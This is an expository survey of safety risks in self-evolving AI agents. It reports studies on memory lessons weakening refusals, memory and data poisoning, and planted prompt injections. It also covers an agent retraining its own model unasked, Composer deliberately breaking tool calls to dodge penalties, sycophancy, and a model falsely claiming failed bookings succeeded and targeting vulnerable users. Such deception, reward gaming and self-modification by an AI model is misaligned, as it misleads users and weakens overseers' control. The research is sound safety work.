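*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless experience can make agents less safe. The study used seven models with fixed weights in simulated websites and households. Each agent first worked on harmless tasks and stored lessons from them. When it got a new task, it retrieved the three most relevant lessons and added them to its prompt. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks and measured the attack success rate. In the experiment shown in the next table, the memory store stayed fixed during the safety tests.

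| Model | Web tasks (BrowserART), % | Web tasks (Agent-SafetyBench), % | Household tasks, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
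| Qwen3, 14 billion | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Some of these increases are small, but they appear in all 21 comparisons. GPT-4o judged the responses and was also one of the models under test, which is a slight weakness. Zhao and colleagues report that the automated scores agreed closely with human ones. A judge that was consistently too strict or too lenient would also have affected the scores both before and after the lessons, so it could produce a false increase only if the lessons changed the agents' responses in a way that misled it.

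In a second experiment, the agents kept adding lessons as they worked, and the researchers tested their safety every 20 steps. The attack success rate rose early and then stayed high. None of the seven models returned to its original level, and safety declined further in longer runs of around 800 steps.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the objection about long prompts here. They removed the lessons and added descriptive detail to the agent's standing instructions until the prompt was as long as before. The table shows the attack success rate on BrowserART.

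| Model | Before learning, % | With lessons, % | Longer instructions, no lessons, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra length accounts for at most 3 points, whereas the lessons added 5 to 16. On household tasks, longer instructions moved the rate by up to 3 points in either direction, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The largest Qwen model's increase on these tasks, from 25.3% to 27.9%, is within that range. The rates for the other four models rose by 7 to 9 points, so the content of the lessons seems to matter.

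### Why stored successes teach an agent to act

Zhao and colleagues read the cases where an agent responded safely without the lessons but unsafely with them, and sorted these cases by main cause.

In some cases, a stored lesson described an action that was harmless where the agent learned it but dangerous elsewhere, such as lighting something, which is a normal part of some household tasks. In other cases, the lesson was generic, such as a routine for opening something and placing an object inside. It contained nothing risky, but it gave the agent a ready-made procedure to follow. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, these two causes accounted for 95% of the cases.

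In the last group of cases, the agent had been failing at the harmful task because its output was badly formatted, and the stored lesson showed it the right format. Such cases were rare in most of the web tests but made up 18% to 39% of cases on household tasks, depending on the model. The agent became more dangerous because it became more competent, without necessarily becoming more willing to do harm.

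Most of the effect, then, comes from lessons about how to get things done. When every task in an agent's experience is harmless, it never has a good reason to refuse, so its memory store fills up with examples of completing tasks. Similarly, the household robot in the earlier example never drove over soft toys, so it never learned that they were safe.

Two other results support this explanation. When the researchers let a GPT-4o agent retrieve more lessons at a time, it became less safe, although each lesson was harmless by itself. They also used integrated gradients to estimate how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. The lessons had a strong influence in every layer, while the influence of the extra instructions in the length test faded in the deeper layers. The integrated gradients result is weaker evidence than the length test, because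 a strong influence on the output isn't necessarily harmful.

If stored examples of acting make an agent more likely to act, stored refusals should make it more likely to refuse. Zhao and colleagues tested this with four models by mixing 50 harmful tasks into their experience and controlling which attempts went into the memory store. When the store held only attempts in which the agent carried out the harmful task, its attack success rate kept rising. Storing refusals, with or without the harmful attempts, largely prevented the rise.

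But the agents with stored refusals also completed fewer harmless tasks, because they had started to refuse those too. An agent can't learn much about where the boundary lies from a memory of refusing one suspicious request. It needs to know why it refused and whether that reason applies to the current task. Adding refusals to memory is therefore only a partial solution, and could make an assistant quite annoying to use.

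Shao and colleagues tried a simpler repair, adding a couple of sentences to the prompt that told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide each case independently. Its refusal rate for malware rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and its attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. That is a worthwhile gain for such a small change, but it recovered only about a quarter of the refusals the agent had lost.

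### When the stored lesson is wrong

An agent can also learn a bad rule about what counts as success from its memory. Shao and colleagues built 40 short cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave an agent a list of past actions with the feedback they had received, then a new request for which the most successful past action would be wrong. In a medical case, an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had memories in which reassurance had been well received. When a user said they had been shot, it offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

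This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Across seven models, agents with the memories gave unsafe responses 71.8% of the time on average, while agents without them gave none. Telling the agents to treat the memories only as references reduced the rate to 51.4%.

The researchers wrote these memories themselves, so the result shows what a misleading memory can do, but not how often one arises. They also simulated a customer service agent that built up its own memories over 100 rounds, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable for most of the first 60 rounds, then its safety suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund sometime after round 50 and received a high rating for it. It then started to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings, which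 is one of several ways that learning from user approval can go wrong.

The experiment is small, but the pattern is worrying for anyone testing an agent, because someone who tested this one at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Safety declined gradually when the models trained their weights, whereas here one memorable event was enough to reduce it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (version 1.5, February 2026). Their report comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as does much of the work by Shao and colleagues, and the two teams share several members. It therefore extends the earlier test but doesn't independently confirm it. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses across the 11 models, calculated from the report's results for each model.

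| Area | No memories, % | With memories, % | With memories and a safety warning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

The warning was a short safety instruction in the prompt, and its effects were inconsistent. In sales, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave unsafe responses in every case when it had memories, but in none when the warning was added. In customer service, it failed every case with or without the warning. Kimi-K2 and Seed-OSS did worse in sales with the warning than without it.

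One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses in any of the four areas, with or without memories. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, was among the models that had often failed the earlier version of the test, so a model can evidently learn to resist this kind of misleading memory. Newer models don't automatically do so, as GPT-5.2's results show. However, in the BrowserART experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17% to 23%. It may be easier to notice a bad rule about refunds than the influence of a sensible note about filling in web forms.

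These percentages are imprecise. Every score is a multiple of ten, which suggests that each area had only ten cases and that a single case moves a model's score by 10 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge, whereas Shao and colleagues had also used a human judge. In sales, nearly half of the responses were unsafe without any memories, but in the earlier test none were. The difference could come from the models, the cases or the judge. The large increases in customer service and medicine are much harder to attribute to these problems.

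All of these models were available by January 2026, and their developers have since released successors. Results can change a lot in one generation, as they did between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, so the exact figures probably don't apply to the models people use now. The general mechanism is harder to dismiss, since it appeared in models from about ten developers.

### Tools and workflows

Agents that write code can also learn by saving it. An agent that has written a program to unpack compressed files can keep it as a tool and use it again later. Shao and colleagues tested what happens when the second use is riskier than the first. In one of their 25 cases, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive. It then gets a similar request, but the new archive might contain a file whose path is written so that a program that doesn't check paths will save it outside the intended folder, perhaps overwriting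 a system file.

Across eight models, 65.5% of these second attempts were unsafe. In some cases, the saved tool had a security hole from the start. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to anonymise customer records by removing names and phone numbers. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes that could help someone identify the patients.

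It is hard to say how much of this is due to learning. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on newer models and found unsafe reuse in 24% to 56% of cases. The rate was zero before the agents could save tools, but only because they had none to reuse. A better comparison would be with an agent that writes new code for each task. That agent might well make the same mistakes, although saving a tool means that one mistake can recur many times.

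Agents also did badly with other people's code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each project into a tool. The best of six models refused 7.3% of the time, and the worst refused only once. The instructions made the task harder than necessary by telling agents to rely mainly on the project's description and treat the code as a reference. When the researchers asked agents to assess safety first, two of the models refused about 69% of the time.

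In the newer test, the effect of a safety reminder from Liu, Yu and colleagues varied widely between models. The share of malicious projects that the agent accepted fell from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 88% to 87% for Kimi-K2. Gemini and Claude could therefore spot most of the malicious code but didn't check for it without the reminder. The reminder helped much less with saved tools. Claude's rate of unsafe reuse stayed at 40%, and Kimi's rose from 40% to 52%.

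Changing an agent's workflow can make the agent less safe without adding any new information. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to search for the workflow that best solved ordinary coding problems, starting from one that simply asked a model for an answer. After 20 rounds, the best workflow asked the model for three separate answers and then had it combine them or pick one. This helps with coding, but the refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

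The researchers found that the final step tended to prefer the more detailed answer, and working malware is more detailed than a refusal. As a rough estimate, if each of the three answers independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step picks a refusal only when all three are refusals, the whole system would refuse 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The match may be partly luck, because a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again, but refusals could fall sharply in this way without any change to the model itself.

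Adding a safety instruction to the final step, where the model chooses among three answers, raised the refusal rate to only 13.1%. The instruction doesn't help much if all three answers contain malware.

### Experience that made agents safer

Liu, Yu and colleagues also studied agents that learned from one another. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run programs and browse the web on its owner's computer, and Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents. An OpenClaw agent keeps its core instructions in a file called SOUL, which it can edit. The researchers let agents read and post on Moltbook for 48 hours, then examined what the agents had changed.

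Some agents rewrote their SOUL files extensively, especially one running on the MiniMax-M2.1 model. Agents that started with strict safety instructions mostly left theirs unchanged. The researchers then gave the MiniMax agent's edited file to four models and tested them with 30 web pages containing hidden instructions, for example to hand over passwords or other secret data. The attacks did not succeed more often against any of the four models.

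| Model | Original file, % | Edited file, % |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 37 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23 | 13 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 53 | 33 |

The first two models each resisted only one more attack out of 30, so it is safer to say that nothing changed. The other two resisted three and six more. All four results depend on one edited file, and the test measured resistance to hidden instructions, not willingness to carry out a user's harmful request.

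The agents probably became more careful because they had spent two days reading security advice. About a third of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook were about safety awareness, such as warnings not to trust strangers' instructions. Similarly, an agent that stores refusals becomes more likely to refuse. The result might have been quite different on a forum full of tips for getting things done quickly.

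### Agents that retrain the model they run on

In the experiments so far, researchers decided how each agent could learn. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular described an agent that chose to retrain a model without being asked. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* concerns a situation that is becoming more common as organisations run AI models on their own computers. To save money and effort, they may use one model for several purposes, including a customer-facing application and the coding agent that maintains it.

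Irregular built such a system around an application that translated plain English into "kelp", a made-up language for querying databases. The model had never seen kelp, and the application got 0% of the test queries right. The researchers told the coding agent that users were receiving wrong answers and asked it to fix this, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights and training software, and it could put a new model into service.

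The coding agent worked out that the model was causing the problem, trained it further and replaced the old version. Because the agent ran on the same model, it also changed every future copy of itself. This was fairly reasonable engineering, since training is a normal way to teach a model a new language and nobody had told the agent not to do it.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious way to fix the application's own code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at it, but they were less reliable at carrying it out. This difficulty may not last. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), published two months later, describes experiments in which a language model edited its own weights.

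Irregular also examined other changes that retraining could cause. In one demonstration, the retrained model could repeat sensitive information from its training data without access to the original source. In another, retraining removed a refusal the model had previously learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the model, including those unrelated to the original fault.

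## What happens when an agent learns from its users?

In most of the experiments so far, a program or a researcher assessed whether an agent had done well. A company can use its customers' reactions instead. When a customer accepts a suggestion, deletes it or complains, the company can turn that reaction into a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains an agent to increase.

Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name, has explained how it does this. Its simplest case is Tab, a model that guesses what a programmer will type next and may show a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with round numbers. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the expected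 reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.25, so training teaches the model to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is below one in four. The real reward is more complicated, but the results are consistent with this. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

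### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can do more damage than Tab because it edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains it on live use.

In each cycle, software in the editor first records how users respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the users' reactions into rewards. A training program then works out how to adjust all the model's weights and produces a new version. Cursor runs this version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions. If the results are good, the new version goes live, and its users supply the data for the next cycle. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

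Cursor has a technical reason to hurry. The rewards show how to improve the version that earned them, and they become a poorer guide as the weights move away from that version. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Longer safety tests would therefore delay Cursor's updates and also make its training less reliable.

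Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different groups of users. The agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. All three figures measure convenience to the user, so they can't show whether Composer became more or less safe.

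### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer could never receive a negative reward for making one. Composer started making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success gets a reward of 1 and failure gets −1, while an example with a broken call is discarded, which has much the same effect as a reward of 0. If Composer has a 30% chance of success, the average reward for a real attempt is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so breaking the call gives a better result. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also gets −1, a real attempt has a higher average reward whenever it has any chance of succeeding.

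Training could have led Composer to break the calls without a plan, although Jackson and colleagues write that it "figured out" the trick and broke them "deliberately". Each failure makes the model less likely to attempt similar tasks, which makes other responses more likely because the probabilities of all its possible responses add up to one. Broken calls would gain the most probability, since training never penalised them.

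In the other, subtler hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, Composer was never penalised for asking too many questions. The share of responses with edits dropped steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the behaviour stabilised, though Jackson and colleagues don't explain the change.

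Tab's reward of 0 for showing nothing creates a similar incentive, which works well there because a programmer who gets no suggestion can keep typing. But when someone asks an agent to fix a bug, repeated questions leave the bug unfixed. The episode also raises a safety concern, since people generally want an agent to ask when it is unsure. Composer's questions looked like caution, but training had reinforced them because they protected its score.

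Cursor has since added feedback on individual mistakes, because one error among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint where the model had made a mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model towards what it would have done with the hint.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores reactions. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users, who want working code and react badly when they don't get it. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas users' reactions to each attempted hack help the company find a flaw to fix.

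Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes recognise a fake environment and try tricks there to get more reward. Training on real work removes that particular problem.

Cursor's two cases fit the argument rather poorly, though. Users probably disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the users' annoyance had no effect on training. Cursor says it found the other hack through monitoring. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model. That is correct, but both hacks happened because the reward didn't capture what users wanted.

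The argument works best when the user notices a fault quickly, suffers from it and reacts in a way that reaches the training program. Code that crashes usually meets these conditions, and Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A hidden security hole doesn't meet them, and neither does malware that a user asked for, because the user is pleased to get it and the harm falls on someone else.

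Meta ran into a version of this last problem with real users. People who use its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get hearts. They then used its predictions as a reward for a Llama model with 70 billion weights, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

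| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye", % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0 |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8 |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, sometimes turn after turn. Users' reactions didn't correct this behaviour. The version that did it most also got the most hearts, though most of the increase probably came from a more cheerful tone.

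The heart predictor sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because users rarely like being refused. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples, but this helped only marginally, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Even so, the safety score fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. Training on ordinary approval can therefore weaken refusals even when no user is malicious.

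Users also gave hearts to very few messages. The 28% increase was from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128, yet the training changed the model for everyone in that test group. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) builds on this work by replacing the single reaction with predictions of several user behaviours over different periods. If a model starts exploiting one of these predictions, developers can see which one and penalise it.

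### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Saying "bye" too often is easy to spot. Flattery is harder, because many users sincerely like it.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The case is relevant here because the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, although this was an ordinary stepwise update rather than continual learning.

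According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reward based on user ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Suppose, for example, that the main reward favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 1 point, while user ratings favour the flattering one by 3. If ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest reply scores higher by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though the main reward hasn't changed.

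The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment is that changes which had each looked beneficial may together have caused the problem.

Before release, the results of OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

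The A/B test couldn't have settled the matter, because it measured much the same thing as the training rewarded. A model trained partly to please users will tend to do well on a test of user satisfaction. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The sudden change probably made the problem easier to notice, since people could compare the new model with the one they had used a few days earlier. A model that became slightly more flattering every five hours could go through about 19 versions in four days without any of them seeming very different from the one before.

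### When people approve of what harms them

In an early statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on "short-term feedback". Experiments suggest that the problem goes well beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility. According to the study's 2025 preprint, such AI also made people less willing to repair conflicts but more trusting of the AI, so a rating collected at the end of the chat would probably be positive.

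There is similar evidence from a real product. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude and found that users favourably rated those with "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk that the AI would undermine a person's own judgement or control. This suggests that training on such ratings could do harm. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the ratings covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

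In an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a model would manipulate or deceive users to get their approval. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, which already had safety training, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users.

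In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users with problems such as drug addiction wanted encouragement to give in. When every simulated user rewarded that encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to give it.

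Most real people would presumably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. When only 2% of users could be manipulated this way, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Those descriptions implied that the users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held with other cues too.

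A made-up example shows how training can teach a model to single out such a small group. Suppose a reply gets a reward of 1 if the user likes it and −1 if not. Giving everyone good advice pleases 98 users out of 100, so the average reward is 0.96. Encouraging everyone's worst impulses pleases only the other two, so the average is −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give each the replies it likes and average 1. That is only 0.04 more than good advice for everyone, which a developer might take for a small improvement. But the reward for each of the two vulnerable users rises from −1 to 1, which pushes the model strongly towards harming them.

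Williams and colleagues found that adding ordinary safety data, even up to 75% of the training mix, had little effect on the harmful advice. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

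Standard tests missed much of this. Scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed about the same after training, and they did not differ from the original model's when only 2% of users were manipulable. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the harmful advice, so a developer could have concluded that the remedy had worked. The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either, since it usually justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

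The researchers built simulated users who rewarded harm, and they describe one of their settings as unrealistic. The models are also old and small, although Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights behaved similarly. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a model that finds and exploits a vulnerable minority, but it doesn't measure how large that minority is in a real product. The later test by Han and colleagues had real users and found a milder problem. Hearts increased most in emotional uses such as role-playing and relationship support, but the published averages couldn't show whether the model treated a few people differently.

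### Users who mislead a learner on purpose

Some users set out to change how a system behaves for everyone. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut down within 16 hours. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, including racist ones and praise for Hitler. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability.

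There is little public evidence that Tay learned from its users, although people often describe it as a learner that its users corrupted. Microsoft did advertise it as a learner, with the pitch that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (Fortune, 2016). According to PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, Tay used its conversations as training data, and attackers skewed the data with a "repeat after me" function.

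*Repeat After Me*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, argues that Tay mostly parroted what people told it to say, which a program can do without learning anything. It quotes the technology site The Verge, which searched the tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies.

Parroting doesn't explain all of Tay's replies. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* points out that Tay's language came from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, so that answer could have come from its original data. Peter Lee of Microsoft took responsibility for the failure but, according to PCWorld, did not explain how the attack worked. It isn't publicly known whether Tay updated its weights that day, stored phrases for later use, or did neither. Tay is therefore poor evidence about how quickly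 a model can learn bad behaviour, although it is good evidence that people will organise to misuse a public chatbot.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) provides firmer evidence from a laboratory experiment. It studied an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the replies. The attacker got the model to sometimes produce a false statement, and rated those replies positively. After training on these ratings along with ordinary ones, the model repeated the falsehood in quite different contexts. Similar attacks made models write insecure code and invent financial news, while scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

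Hillel and colleagues used models with 7 billion weights, and in one main experiment 200 of the 2,000 training examples were false ratings. A large company collects far more feedback, which might dilute an attack. But Hillel and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, in which case the extra feedback would offer less protection. Voluntary feedback can also be sparse, as Meta's chatbot shows. If only one message in a thousand gets a reaction, a small organised group could supply a noticeable part of the total.

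### Planting false memories

An attacker can influence one person's assistant without affecting its training. If the assistant has a memory store, putting a misleading statement in a web page or document it reads may be enough.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, uses a notation that makes the danger clear. Before session *t*, the agent retrieves

*c*<sub>*t*</sub> = ρ(*M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

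where *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the user's prompt, *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is the memory left by earlier sessions and ρ is the retrieval method. If the agent reads a poisoned document in session 3 and saves a false note about it, the note can still influence session 40. By then the document may be gone, and the user's new request can be entirely innocent.

Companies already try to influence what AI assistants remember for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. When a user clicks one, the user's assistant receives a request for a summary along with instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but this count doesn't measure how often the attempts succeed.

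In controlled tests for *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tried to plant false memories about users in AI assistants through documents, web pages and code repositories. The assistants saved them in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. When an assistant later retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

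These percentages describe separate stages, and *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against reading the last one as the success rate of a whole attack. If an assistant saved a false memory 95% of the time, retrieved it in 30% of relevant conversations (an invented figure) and then acted on it 75% of the time, the attack would succeed in about 21% of those conversations. A memory that the assistant never retrieves does no harm, but an attacker can wait, because a saved memory could be retrieved in any later conversation.

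*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of memory attack on two agents and found an average success rate of about 50%. Existing defences against prompt injection, in which hidden text gives an agent instructions, provided incomplete protection. Agents that read and wrote memory more readily were easier to attack, but a personal assistant that saves little and rarely consults its notes is less useful to its owner.

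## Can an agent recognise an unfamiliar situation and act safely in it?

An agent that noticed it was in an unfamiliar situation could stop and ask someone, then learn from the answer instead of from its own guess. It would need to recognise that an input was out-of-distribution (OOD) and then have something safe to do. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs work well on some kinds of change and badly on others. Researchers have proved that asking for help can prevent disasters, but the proofs rely on conditions that a real deployment could easily violate.

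### How a detector scores an input

An OOD detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest detectors use the model's own confidence. For example, a model that plays a video game gives each possible move a probability. If the highest probability is 0.97, the model is confident, and if it is only 0.3, the detector treats the situation as unfamiliar. This needs almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. But training only shapes a model's confidence on inputs like its training data. On other inputs, the model can be confident and wrong, like the cat-and-dog classifier when it is given a picture of a fox.

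Other detectors measure how far a new input lies from familiar ones, as the hotel robot did with faces. On the way to an answer, a network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, which these detectors use as coordinates. A method called Deep-SVDD trains a network to pack familiar examples into the smallest possible sphere and uses an input's distance from the sphere's centre as its score. Distance detectors can only detect differences that the features preserve.

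A developer can also train several models on the same data from different random starting weights. Training pushes them to agree on familiar inputs but not on others, so disagreement suggests that an input is unfamiliar. The method fails if all the models have learned the same wrong rule.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can work well when the change is large. *Generative Control as Optimization* (2026) tested one on a robot-control model that had learned one set of tasks and was then given another. The detector scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while the comparison method scored 0.53. In its best version, the detector caught 84% of unfamiliar cases and wrongly flagged 10% of familiar ones.

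Even a detector with those figures could raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose 10 situations in every 1,000 are unfamiliar. The detector would catch about 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 13 would be genuine. Whoever answers the alarms might soon stop reading them carefully.

### The coin and the wall

A small change in how an input looks can completely change what the agent should do. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level, avoids monsters and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent often ran past it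 to the wall.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, could still dodge monsters and cross gaps, but it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin, because going right had always led to the coin in training.

The agent couldn't have learned from the training levels which goal was correct, because both goals earned the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. Benjamin Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop. If a vase is later in the way, breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and everything the robot has seen is consistent with all three possibilities.

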